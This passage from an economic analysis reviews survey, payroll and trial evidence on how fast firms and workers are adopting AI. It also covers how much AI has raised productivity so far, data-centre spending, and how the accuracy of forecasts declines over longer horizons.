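The Atlanta Fed questions senior executives, who should know what their firm does. The Census Bureau doesn't specify who should answer, and 10–11% of its respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI. Differences in who answers can't fully explain the gap between surveys, because the European survey goes to managers responsible for IT. It found that 26% of German firms used AI in early 2025, but German executives' answers a year later implied 65%. Executives may also overstate their use of AI because they feel pressure to look efficient.

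Payment records can measure business spending on AI without relying on anyone's memory. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) cites an index from the corporate-card company Ramp, in which more than half of businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. However, Ramp's customers are not a random sample of firms, and the index misses free tools and AI features inside other software.

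| What the figure counts | When | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | Nov 2025–Jan 2026 | 32% |
| US workers who use generative AI for their job | Nov 2025 | 41% |
| US firms that use large language models, weighted by employment (executives' answers) | Nov 2025 | 54% |
| US firms that use any AI, weighted by employment (executives' answers) | Nov 2025 | 78% |
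| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI | Sept 2026 | Over 50% |

None of these figures is the true rate of adoption. For a forecast, the growth in adoption in one survey with constant wording is more useful than the level of adoption in any of them.

### The Census Bureau's figures

Between November 2025 and February 2026, the Census Bureau added detailed questions about AI to its regular business survey. About 117,000 businesses answered, roughly 10% of those it contacted. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues report in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) that 18% of firms used AI in at least one function and that, based on firms' plans, 22% would be using it within six months. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, 50–60% used AI.

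AI use still differs between sectors. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the AI use rate in early May was 39.7% in information, 33.9% in finance and insurance, and around 14% in retail.

Most adopters use AI in only a few parts of the firm. The Census Bureau lists 15 business functions, and 57% of adopters used AI in three or fewer of them. Adopters most often used it in sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Production, distribution and sourcing were the least common uses, so AI had hardly reached the physical side of most businesses. Two-thirds of firms used AI only to help people with tasks, and just 2% reported that it had reduced employment. Bonney and colleagues report that 71% of the firms that replaced tasks with AI replaced only a small number of them.

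Employees sometimes use AI without a decision from management. Workers used AI for their tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function. The most common uses of generative AI were writing or editing, searching for information and analysing documents.

The rate has risen steadily since. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's table of the Census Bureau's results, gives 17.3% for the two weeks ending November 16, 2025 and 25.0% for the two weeks ending November 1, 2026. The second figure is based on a differently worded question. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that an executive order led the Bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI" instead of AI from October 19. The new wording seems to have made little difference, since the rate was 24.6% just before the change and 24.2% just after.

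If all firms eventually adopt AI along a logistic curve, the past year's growth implies that adoption takes about nine years to go from 10% to 90%. Half of firms would use AI by early 2029 and about 80% by the end of 2031. Several of the industrial machines Mansfield studied took 20 years or more to reach all the major firms in their industries, so by this measure AI is spreading fairly fast, though not faster than every earlier technology. The comparison puts AI at a slight disadvantage, because Mansfield's machines suited particular industries, while the Census Bureau also counts businesses such as hairdressers and roofers. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from about 30% to 40.7% in roughly eight months, which implies that going from 10% to 90% would take them six or seven years.

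A high adoption rate can also reflect very light use, because a clinic counts as a user if its receptionist drafted one letter with AI during the two-week survey period. Health care, where rules are strict and mistakes are dangerous, stood at 25.3% in the latest results, slightly above the national average.

### What executives report

The Atlanta Fed's 78% is the American result from an international survey described in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026). Researchers asked almost 6,000 senior executives in four countries the same questions between November 2025 and January 2026. In the United States and Britain, they recruited participants by phone to confirm their jobs and did not pay them, because paid online surveys of executives often attract impostors. On average, 69% of firms used some kind of AI. The rate was 71% in Britain, 65% in Germany and 59% in Australia.

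The executives themselves used AI for an average of about an hour and a half a week. About 28% never used it, 41% used it for up to an hour, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. The average among British executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

Firms reported small effects from AI. Over the previous three years, more than 90% had seen no effect on employment and 89% had seen none on productivity, measured as sales per employee. Even if every firm that noticed a change in productivity used AI, five out of six firms using AI had noticed no change. The average productivity gain across all firms was 0.29% over that period.

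Executives expected much more from the next three years, and American employees disagreed with them about jobs.

| Expected effect of AI on their own firm over three years | Productivity | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| Executives in all four countries | +1.4% | −0.7% |
| US executives | +2.3% | −1.2% |
| US employees | +0.9% | +0.5% |

Executives decide whom to hire, so their employment forecasts probably deserve more weight than employees' forecasts, although they cover only existing firms. British executives who expected job cuts thought about two-thirds of the cuts would come from hiring fewer people. Employees may know better how much time AI saves on a given task, but they may also find it unpleasant to predict fewer jobs at their own firm.

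The average productivity forecast of 1.4% depends heavily on how the economists counted one of the five answers executives could pick, "more than 5%". They counted it as 7.5%, and about 12% of executives chose it. If those executives had gains of 20% in mind, the average would be about 2.9%. The survey therefore can't show whether a minority of firms expect a transformation, but it does show that most do not, since 60% expected no effect on productivity.

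Yotzov and colleagues show that these executives predict their own sales and employment well a year ahead. That record is weaker support for a three-year forecast about a technology that changes every few months. Nearly all the answers also came before the rapid growth in coding agents during 2026.

### First use compared with the PC and the internet

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming reused a question about computers from a 1984 government survey to ask about generative AI. They found that 27% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs about two years after the launch of ChatGPT. In 1984, three years after IBM introduced its PC, 25% used a computer for their jobs.

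Later data allow a comparison with the PC at the same age. In late 2025, three years after ChatGPT's release, the share using generative AI at work was 40.7%, according to FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, which continues the survey. It reached 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. First use at work has therefore clearly spread faster than it did with the PC, as the published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concludes. The lead is larger when use at home is included. A St. Louis Fed summary, also called *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, reports that generative AI reached in two years a level of use that took the internet about five years and PCs about twelve.

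Consumer use of generative AI has kept growing. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that 62% of people in the United States used it at work or in their personal lives in May 2026. ChatGPT had about 300 million weekly users worldwide in December 2024, and OpenAI announced in September 2026 that the number had reached 1.2 billion.

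Amodei is right that AI has outpaced earlier technologies in first use. But a computer in 1984 cost thousands of dollars, and a firm that bought one for a secretary probably expected her to use it for much of the day, whereas a chatbot is free to try. We can't make the same comparison for intensity of use, because nobody measured the share of working hours people spent at computers in 1984 in a comparable way.

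The early pace of adoption hasn't lasted either. The share of workers who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from almost nothing to 28.2% in the 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, then by 11 points in the next 21 months. But growth has picked up again. The share who use AI for their job at all rose by 10 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026, after rising by 2 points in the three quarters before that.

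### Europe

Bick and colleagues also surveyed workers in six European countries in January and February 2026. On average, 32% used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 43% in the United States. The share ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in Britain. Among firms in the European Union with at least ten employees, the share using AI for any purpose stayed near 8% from 2021 to 2023, then rose to 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. That year it was above 35% in Denmark, Finland and Sweden but below 10% in Poland, Greece and Romania.

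The differences in intensity are much larger. Americans used AI in 5.2% of their working hours, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times the share in Germany, France and Italy, even though the same chatbots were available in all these countries at the same time. Comin and Mestieri found this pattern for older technologies, which now reach most countries quickly but are used much more heavily in some than in others.

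Occupations, industries, firm sizes and workers' characteristics account for a little over half of the difference in AI adoption between Europe and the United States. Whether employers encourage people to use AI accounts for nearly all the rest. Training, by contrast, did not predict whether workers used AI. Encouragement may be partly a result of usefulness, since a manager has little reason to recommend a tool that doesn't help. Still, the large difference in use between countries with access to the same models is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

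### More users or heavier use

The time AI saves is the product of how many people use it, how much they use it and how much it helps. FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives American figures from the same quarterly survey that separate these three factors. The last three rows are calculated from the first three.

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
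| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% | +39% |
| Share of all working hours with AI | 4.1% | 6.3% | +54% |
| Share of all working hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% | +38% |
| Share of a weekly user's hours with AI | 14.5% | 16.1% | +11% |
| Minutes saved per hour of use | 23 | 21 | −10% |
| Share of a weekly user's hours saved | 5.7% | 5.6% | −1% |

The total time saved grew almost exactly as fast as the number of users, because the saving per user did not change. The average user spent slightly more time with AI but saved slightly less per hour of use. AI models improved greatly over those 21 months, but these answers show no sign that better models made the typical user more productive.

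New users may explain some of this, because people who start late probably use AI less than the enthusiasts who came first. The average can then stay flat while every individual uses it more. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that experienced users apply AI to more tasks, and that people whose jobs include one task that suits AI well are more likely to use it for their other tasks. They suggest that once workers have learned the tool, they can apply it to other tasks with little extra effort. If so, today's beginners will use AI more in a few years even if the models don't improve.

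For now, light use limits AI's effect on output more than the number of users does. If every American worker used AI as today's weekly users do, it would assist 16% of working hours and save 5.6% of all working hours, 3.4 percentage points more than it saves now. Spread over five years, that increase would add about 0.7 points a year to labour productivity growth, if people put the saved time to equally good use. A larger effect would require heavier use, which has grown slowly in recent data, or more time saved per hour of use, which has fallen.

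The share of working hours assisted by AI is following a curve that would take it from 10% to 90% in about 17 years. That is much closer to the 20 years that would fit Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis than to the eight that would count strongly against it. On the same curve, AI would assist about 22% of working hours by the end of 2031.

Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they did with AI. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But AI use never exceeded 70% among the people who did a given task, and the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that it reached half for fewer than 3% of tasks.

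This is somewhat hard to reconcile with Patel's view that missing abilities explain the delay. Accountants who prepare reports without AI have access to the same models as those who use it. If ability were the only obstacle, people who do the same task would mostly make the same choice. However, the task labels are broad, and "preparing reports" may mean a routine summary in one office and a delicate negotiation in another. The gain from using AI may also be too small for the choice to matter much. Clerical workers are clearer evidence against Patel's view. Researchers had predicted that AI could do much of their work, but these workers use it less than those predictions implied, possibly because of privacy rules and limited technical skills.

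Surveys of hours miss the work AI agents do unattended, an omission that will matter more each year. A programmer who gives an agent a job and goes to a two-hour meeting may report five minutes of use. In the European comparison, the economists also counted the highest answer, more than four hours a day, as exactly four. Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to September 2026, while the share of American working hours with AI had been growing by less than 30% a year. Anthropic sells worldwide and has taken customers from its rivals, but those reasons alone can't explain such a large difference. A small group of users, many of them programmers, must be running far more AI than their own working hours suggest. Allen notes that such heavy use in a few areas could justify AI companies' investment.

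The Census Bureau's results are also consistent with extremely heavy use in software and light use almost everywhere else. Intensity could therefore rise very quickly in any other occupation where agents begin to work unattended, and a survey of workers' hours might miss the start of that rise. Each industry's spending on AI would be a better early sign. If insurers or hospitals began to spend as much on AI per employee as software companies do now, AI would probably be doing much more of their work, even if their staff reported using it for the same few hours a week.

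## What AI has done to productivity so far

American workers produced 2.4% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. *Productivity and Costs* (2026), from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), puts average productivity growth since late 2019 at 2.3% a year. That is clearly faster than the 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, before the pandemic, but only about as fast as the 2.2% average since 1947.

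Economists disagree about how much of this growth comes from AI, but few think it is a large share. The contribution may look small because AI is less useful at work than in demonstrations, because its benefits take time to arrive, or because statisticians are missing them. Existing models could still produce large gains by 2031 if the benefits are only delayed, but if the technology is weak, its effect will stay small until the models improve.

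### The productivity J-curve

In 2021, the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson provided the main argument for a hidden delay. Suppose a firm keeps the same staff and machines throughout and normally produces output worth 100. One year its employees spend 4% of their time redesigning their work around AI, so the firm sells only 96. The next year, the new way of working lets it produce 106.

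| | Before | During reorganisation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output that statisticians count | 100 | 96 | 106 |
| Uncounted improvement, at cost | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Everything the firm produced | 100 | 100 | 106 |
| Measured change in productivity | | −4% | +10.4% |
| Change when everything counts | | 0% | +6% |

The total gain in the official figures is correct, but its timing is wrong. The figures also exclude the improvement from the firm's capital. If investments of this kind usually earn 25% a year, 1 of the extra 6 is an ordinary return on the 4 the firm invested, and only the other 5 is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP).

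The same correction works for a whole economy. Let u be uncounted investment as a share of everything the economy produces, and s the share of income that comes from past uncounted investment. If hours and ordinary capital stay constant,

measured productivity growth = (true TFP growth + s × growth of uncounted capital − u × growth of uncounted investment) / (1 − u).

Suppose true TFP grows by 1.5% a year, u and s are both 2%, uncounted investment grows by 50% in a year, and the capital it has built up grows by 20%. Measured TFP growth is then about 0.9%. If the investment later stops growing but the capital still grows by 20%, measured growth rises to 1.9%, although true TFP growth is still 1.5%.

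The J-curve can explain only a limited amount, because uncounted investment hides growth only when it rises. To hide one percentage point of American growth, it would have to rise by about 1% of GDP, or $340 billion, in one year, and by as much again the next year to hide another point.

Typical firms don't seem to have spent enough on AI in 2025 for a J-curve to hide much productivity growth. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 American executives, mostly chief financial officers, between November 2025 and January 2026. Their firms had median annual revenue of $46 million. Median spending on AI was $2,000 in 2025, and executives planned a median of $35,000 for 2026. If every dollar spent on AI came with ten dollars of uncounted staff time, that time would equal about 0.04% of revenue in 2025 and 0.8%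 in 2026. The 2026 amount could be enough to hide some growth. A few very large firms spent much more, so any hidden growth in 2025 would have had to come mainly from them.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the investment that accompanied computers and software would raise the level of total factor productivity by 15.9%, according to Alex Imas's *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of the research up to March 2026. But that investment built up over many years, so the estimate is weak evidence of how much growth from AI could be going unmeasured after three years.

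The most direct evidence on AI comes from American manufacturers. Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that businesses, especially older ones, became less productive at first when they used AI in production. Those that had started using it before 2017 later grew faster, if they survived. Imas takes this study as a sign that early losses from integrating AI may be hiding gains in national figures too. The dip could also mean that some manufacturers bought systems that didn't suit them, and leaving out the businesses that closed makes the recovery look better than it was. These manufacturers also weren't using today's generative AI, which a firm can try without changing its production line.

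A useless technology would also have lowered the example firm's output to 96, but output would then have returned only to 100. The J-curve is therefore hard to test while firms are still reorganising, because its defenders can always say that the gains are yet to come. It would be refuted for AI if firms that spent heavily on AI training and reorganisation in 2024 and 2025, and then stopped, still produced no more per hour by 2029 than similar firms that had spent little. That result would show that the missing output had not been an investment in later productivity. The comparison would have to include firms that closed or gave up on AI.

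National figures are a poor test of the J-curve, because it is consistent with both weak and strong growth. Imas suggested that the economy might still be on the falling part of the curve, which would explain why AI's gains were hard to see. Brynjolfsson wrote in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains had become visible because the economy was moving into the rising part.

### Trials with individual workers

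Waiting longer will produce growth only if AI helps people do their jobs. To test whether it does, researchers have compared people who had AI tools with similar people who did not, usually assigning the tools at random. The table gives some of the results in Imas's review.

| Work | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | 5,172 support agents | 14–15% more issues resolved per hour |
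| Programming at three companies | Nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more completed code changes |
| Consulting tasks within AI's abilities | 758 consultants | 25% faster, with better results |
| Consulting tasks beyond AI's abilities | The same consultants | 19 percentage points worse |
| Reading mammograms | 105,934 women at screening | 44% fewer readings, 29% more cancers found |
| Running a small business in Kenya | 640 owners | No average effect on revenue or profit |
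| Programming in familiar projects | 16 experienced developers | 19% slower |

AI helps with many tasks, but the effect depends heavily on the worker and the task. Less experienced support agents resolved 30–35% more issues per hour with AI, while the best agents gained almost nothing. Among Kenyan businesses using AI, those already doing well improved by about 15%, but struggling ones did 8–10% worse. Consultants who used AI on tasks beyond its abilities did badly, apparently because they trusted wrong answers that were stated confidently.

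In early 2025, the nonprofit METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24%. Afterwards they believed AI had reduced it by 20%, but their completion time had increased by 19%.

METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools. It reported in February 2026 that developers were probably faster with AI by then, but that it could not reliably measure the speedup. Many developers were no longer willing to do some tasks without AI, and these were probably the tasks where AI helped most.

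The developers' mistaken belief about their own speed still matters because most national estimates of time saved rely on workers' reports. Using such reports, the St. Louis Fed estimated in 2025 that generative AI had raised American labour productivity by up to 1.1–1.3% since ChatGPT's release. The Penn Wharton Budget Model put AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points. The first estimate covers labour productivity over about three years and the second TFP over one, but most of the difference comes from their assumptions.

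Using AI to work faster can also leave people with weaker skills later. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library, half of them with AI. The AI group finished only about two minutes sooner and scored 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. A company that relied on AI in this way might have fewer people in five years who could find the AI's mistakes. Within the AI group, engineers who asked the AI to explain its code scored much higher than those who handed over the whole task.

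Nearly all these trials tested assistants that help a person with one task at a time. They provide little evidence about agents that work for hours on their own, which could save much more time per task but also leave people more to check.

### Why the gains shrink

In an early trial, programmers using GitHub's AI assistant finished a set task in 56% less time. If such work takes up a third of a programmer's week, the assistant saves 19% of the week. A company whose programmers earn 5% of its wages would then save labour worth 0.9% of its wage bill. The national average would be pulled down further by companies that employ no programmers.

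Actual savings may be smaller still. Researchers choose tasks that suit AI and often teach participants to use it, but only 36% of workers in a survey by the consultancy BCG felt properly trained. A programmer who finishes early may also have to wait for a colleague to review the code, or may take a longer break.

Some of a firm's gains from AI may be sales taken from other firms. In field experiments in online retail, AI chatbots for customers increased sales by 16%, but if those customers would otherwise have bought the same goods elsewhere, national output didn't change. Quality can also fall as output grows. Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books released tripled between 2022 and 2025, while their average quality fell. They still thought readers might benefit considerably from the wider choice, so neither the number of books nor their average quality is a good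 measure of the gain.

Studies of whole firms give mixed results. A study of more than 12,000 European firms from 2019 to 2024 estimated that adopting AI raised labour productivity by 4% on average. Each extra percentage point that firms spent on training added 5.9 points to the gain. This supports the idea that firms gain more from AI when they make complementary investments, although well-run firms may simply invest more in both AI and training. An American study of the years before 2019 found that firms with more AI specialists had grown faster, by about 20% in sales and 18% in employment over eight years. Their sales per worker did not improve, because they had used AI mainly to develop new products.

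### What executives perceive and what they sell

Baslandze and colleagues measured the productivity gain from AI in two ways. They first asked executives directly how much AI had changed output per worker. The average answer for 2025 was 1.8%. They also asked how much AI had changed revenue and employment, and calculated

implied productivity gain = AI's effect on revenue − AI's effect on employment.

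The implied gain averaged only 0.6%. At least three-quarters of the firms had none, so a minority produced the whole average. For 2026, the executives expected a gain of 3.0% when asked directly, compared with an implied gain of 1.8%.

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue probably lags behind improvements in the work. They point out that the 1.8% gain executives perceived in 2025 matches the 1.8% implied by their revenue forecasts for 2026. That would mean perceived improvements take about a year to reach sales, a much shorter delay than with electricity.

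However, the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives who may have overestimated AI's effect in 2025, as the developers in METR's study did. But members of the survey panel have accurately predicted their own firms' sales a year ahead, which is a reason to take the forecast seriously. If the revenue effects that executives report for 2026 again imply only 0.6%, a one-year delay can't explain the gap.

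A gain of 0.6% would have been about a fifth of the growth in American productivity in 2025. The national effect was probably smaller, because a firm that uses AI to take customers from a rival reports higher revenue, but the rival may not attribute its loss to AI. Executives in the four-country survey reported much smaller gains, averaging 0.29% over three years.

Investment in equipment explains only about 15% of the surveyed firms' productivity gains from AI, whereas it explained roughly half of productivity gains in the 1990s, when firms were adopting computers. According to Baslandze and colleagues, subscriptions, services and training make up 54% of AI spending at large firms and 65% at smaller ones. These firms can start quickly because other companies own the expensive equipment. They can also cancel a subscription easily, so their low spending on equipment does not show that they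 have committed to reorganising.

### Danish wages and American hiring

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of AI use in Denmark to official records for 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that suit AI. Where employers provided chatbots and training, 93% of workers had used AI at work and 28% used it every day. But two years after ChatGPT came out, AI had not measurably changed the average worker's earnings, wages or recorded hours. The data were precise enough to rule out effects larger than 2%.

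This is strong evidence that chatbots had not changed Danish workers' pay by the end of 2024, but weaker evidence about productivity. If someone on a fixed salary completes 3% more work in the same hours, their output per hour rises but their pay and recorded hours stay the same. Some of the saved time also went into new work. About 8% of chatbot users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, and the share was 17% where employers encouraged AI use.

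The evidence from hiring is more striking but harder to interpret. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records up to September 2025 to study workers aged 22 to 25. They found that employment of these workers in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by about 15–16% compared with less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers had held up. A study of 285,000 American firms found that those adopting generative AI hired fewer junior staff.

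Morgan Frank and colleagues, however, found that the risk of unemployment in exposed occupations had begun rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors later clarified that, once they account for what was happening at each firm, the decline is statistically clear only from 2024. Imas thinks 2022 is too early for AI to have affected jobs and expects 2024 to prove the right starting point. Even if AI did reduce junior hiring, this wouldn't show that it raised productivity. A firm might hire fewer graduates because it expects AI to do their work later, and then find that AI can't.

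### The dispute over the American figures

Until early 2026, Imas thought that the gains in trials had not yet reached national statistics. He changed his mind in March, after BLS lowered its estimate of job growth by about 403,000 while estimates of GDP stayed strong. If fewer people produced the same output, each must have produced more. Brynjolfsson calculated that productivity grew by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade.

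The revision was small, since 403,000 jobs are about a quarter of a percent of American employment. The case for an AI effect depends on how fast productivity was already growing. Jason Furman, a former White House economist who had been sceptical, calculated in March that productivity was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast just before the pandemic. He agreed with Brynjolfsson that AI might be contributing.

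Carollo and colleagues conclude in the Federal Reserve staff paper, published in November, that the pickup in productivity growth mostly reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. The timing supports this. Productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the last three quarters of 2023, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Is high productivity growth returning*, when ChatGPT was about a year old and few workers could have used it enough to affect national output.

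Self-reported time savings also suggest that AI's contribution has been modest. From the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2026, the share of all working hours that workers reported saving rose by about a third of a percentage point a year. If they judged their savings correctly and used all the time productively, AI added about 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth. This is less than half of the 0.8-point difference between growth since 2019 and growth in the previous business cycle. The estimate could be too low because it leaves out new products and agents that work unattended, but METR's study of developers shows that it could also be much too high.

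Frey cites a much lower figure from the San Francisco Fed, which shows productivity growing by only 0.2% in the year to the end of 2025. This measure excludes gains from working people and machines harder, as when a factory adds a night shift without buying new equipment. Frey compares it with the headline rate of 1.8%, but that is one quarter's growth converted to an annual rate. Furman's figure for the whole year was 2.8%.

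Even that comparison isn't quite fair, because the San Francisco Fed series that Frey cites for adjusted labour productivity appears to measure TFP instead. More capital per worker and better-qualified workers would then explain part of the gap, and more intensive use of existing capacity would explain the rest. TFP growth of 0.2% would leave little room for a visible AI effect in 2025, but the figures could still miss an effect, because uncounted investment lowers measured TFP as well.

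Syverson (2026), one of the economists behind the J-curve, proposes looking for AI's effect by checking whether productivity has accelerated more in industries that use AI heavily, such as information and finance, than in mining, construction and restaurants. Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that industries that had adopted more AI tended to have faster productivity growth. But AI adoption explained little of the change in national productivity, most of which came from a small number of industries.

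An effect from AI is most likely to be visible in the information industry, which includes publishing, telecommunications and data centres. Its output per worker grew by 13.7% in the year to the second quarter of 2026, compared with 2.2% for the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The industry employs only 1.8% of workers, but each produces about four times as much as the average worker, so the industry accounts for roughly 7% of output. Its productivity had grown by 7.7% a year since 2010, so the extra six points would have added about 0.4 points to national growth. Because the industry includes data centres, some of this may be growth in the supply of computing rather than a benefit from using AI.

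Statisticians may also miss gains that have nothing to do with reorganisation. If AI helps doctors find more cancers with the same number of scans, counting scans will miss the benefit. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because programs now include AI features. If a program costs 10% more because it does more, but statisticians treat the whole increase as inflation, they understate output. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Early Estimates of AI's Economic Impact* examines whether AI requires entirely new kinds of statistics or just better data in a few areas. Measurement errors like these have always existed, however, and they lower measured growth only if they are getting larger.

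### The third quarter of 2026

Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the latest quarter, the fastest since 2020, while hours worked did not change. This may not be evidence of a breakthrough, because productivity rose by only 1.2% over the three months, and a small change in the data can alter the annual rate considerably. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) reported the first estimate of 3.6% on November 5. A month later, BLS raised it by more than a percentage point, almost entirely because of new data on output.

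Rising productivity has plausible causes besides AI. Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said in Marketplace's *Worker productivity is rising, but compensation hasn't kept up* (2026) that businesses had invested heavily in equipment and research, and that people who had found better jobs after the pandemic were staying in them and getting better at them. Manufacturing productivity fell slightly over the year, so whatever is raising national productivity has not reached factories.

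Past technology booms lasted long enough to stand out from such fluctuations. Productivity grew by nearly 3% a year from 1995 to 2004, and by more than 2.5% a year for a decade or longer in other booms, according to the Economic Innovation Group's *Understanding AI and productivity*. A year of 2.4% growth is below those rates.

Brynjolfsson has a bet with the economist Robert Gordon that uses a lower threshold. According to geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here*, Brynjolfsson wins if productivity grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year for almost seven years, so about 0.8% a year for the rest of the decade would be enough. But much of the growth so far came before firms used generative AI, so a win would not show that AI was the cause.

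Pethokoukis (2026), in *What the Federal Reserve Is Saying*, expects businesses to be eager to announce when their AI investments pay off. Such announcements would be weak evidence, because executives already perceive gains three times as large as their companies' revenue implies.

### Data-centre spending

AI can raise GDP without making anyone who uses it more productive, because building data centres counts towards GDP. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that Americans spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. This exceeds the earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he calculated that GDP would have been only about 0.3% lower without the extra spending.

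The effect is small because most of the equipment comes from abroad. If a company buys a $100 server and $90 of that pays for imports, statisticians add $100 to investment and subtract $90 for imports, so GDP rises by $10. Furman assumes imports make up 75% of the extra spending, which leaves about 0.3% of GDP.

AI has also raised share prices, and shareholders have spent part of their gains. Together, the data centres and the stock market boom raised GDP by about 0.6%, not counting any productivity gain from using AI. Furman believes that a small productivity gain has begun, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". He had suggested the same thing less cautiously in March.

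Quarterly GDP reports make it easy to confuse the two effects. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reported that investment in computers grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 and that GDP grew by 3.4%. But *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (Econbrowser, 2026) explains that growth was faster than in the previous quarter mainly because businesses added to their stocks of unsold goods. Goods add to measured output per hour when firms produce them, whether or not anyone later buys them.

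Data centres may also be taking money and workers from other projects. Excluding data centres and related equipment, private investment fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. Spending on other commercial and industrial construction, apart from power, fell by 13% in a year. Furman's model includes one way data centres could displace other investment, which is by raising interest rates and so discouraging house building.

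The new computers should eventually raise productivity like any other capital. If the country's capital stock is worth 3.5 years of output, extra investment of 1.3% of GDP increases that stock by about 0.4% in a year. With capital earning 40% of income, this would raise labour productivity by about 0.15%, before allowing for chips that wear out or become obsolete. The effect could be larger if AI lets customers do much more with each computer, or close to zero if the data centres are half empty.

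Investment may still grow a lot. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that the planned American data centres would require an average of 3.6% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than the railways or electrification took. In Furman's model, if the boom ended and AI companies' share prices lost their gains, GDP growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second. GDP growth could therefore slow because of AI even as the people using it became more productive.

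## Whether forecasts get worse as the horizon grows

Any estimate of AI's effect on the economy in 2031 is now a forecast about five years ahead. A forecast that distant may be worse than a nearer one in three ways. It may be less accurate, ending up further from the outcome. It may be less informative, because it rules out less. Or it may be less well calibrated, so that, for example, events a forecaster calls 70% likely happen only half the time. Forecasters can rarely avoid losing accuracy and information as they look further ahead, but they can stay calibrated by admitting how much they don't know.

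### Wider ranges

Suppose annual growth in output per hour averages 2%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, and growth in one year doesn't affect growth in the next. The standard deviation of total growth over h years is then 1.5 × √h percentage points. To be right 80% of the time, a forecaster needs a range that extends 1.28 standard deviations on either side of the expected value. The table ignores compounding.

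| Years ahead | Expected total growth | 80% range | Chance that the outcome is within 1.9 points of the expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.1% to 3.9% | 80% |
| 5 | 10% | 5.7% to 14.3% | 43% |
| 10 | 20% | 13.9% to 26.1% | 31% |

A forecaster who gives these ranges is as well calibrated at ten years as at one, although the ten-year range is more than three times as wide. A forecaster who kept the one-year margin of 1.9 points would be right only 31% of the time at ten years.

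Average growth per year becomes easier to predict over longer horizons, because good and bad years partly cancel out. The ten-year range is 1.4% to 2.6% a year. But this assumes that the forecaster knows the long-run average is 2%. If that average is uncertain, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the error builds up every year. The range for total growth over ten years widens to between 11% and 29%, while the one-year range hardly changes.

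*An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Lunsford and West, 2024), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, tests whether simple statistical models produce forecast ranges of the right width. Lunsford and West used about 150 years of data on ten variables, including productivity growth, inflation and interest rates, in 7 to 18 countries per variable. They fitted each model to 48 years of data and calculated a 68% range for the average over the next 10, 25 and 50 years. Then they moved forward a year and repeated this. If a model is calibrated, 68% of the outcomes fall inside its ranges. The table gives the median results for variables that tend to return to an average, such as growth and inflation.

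| What the model assumes | 10 years | 25 years | 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each year is independent of the last | 50% | 42% | 27% |
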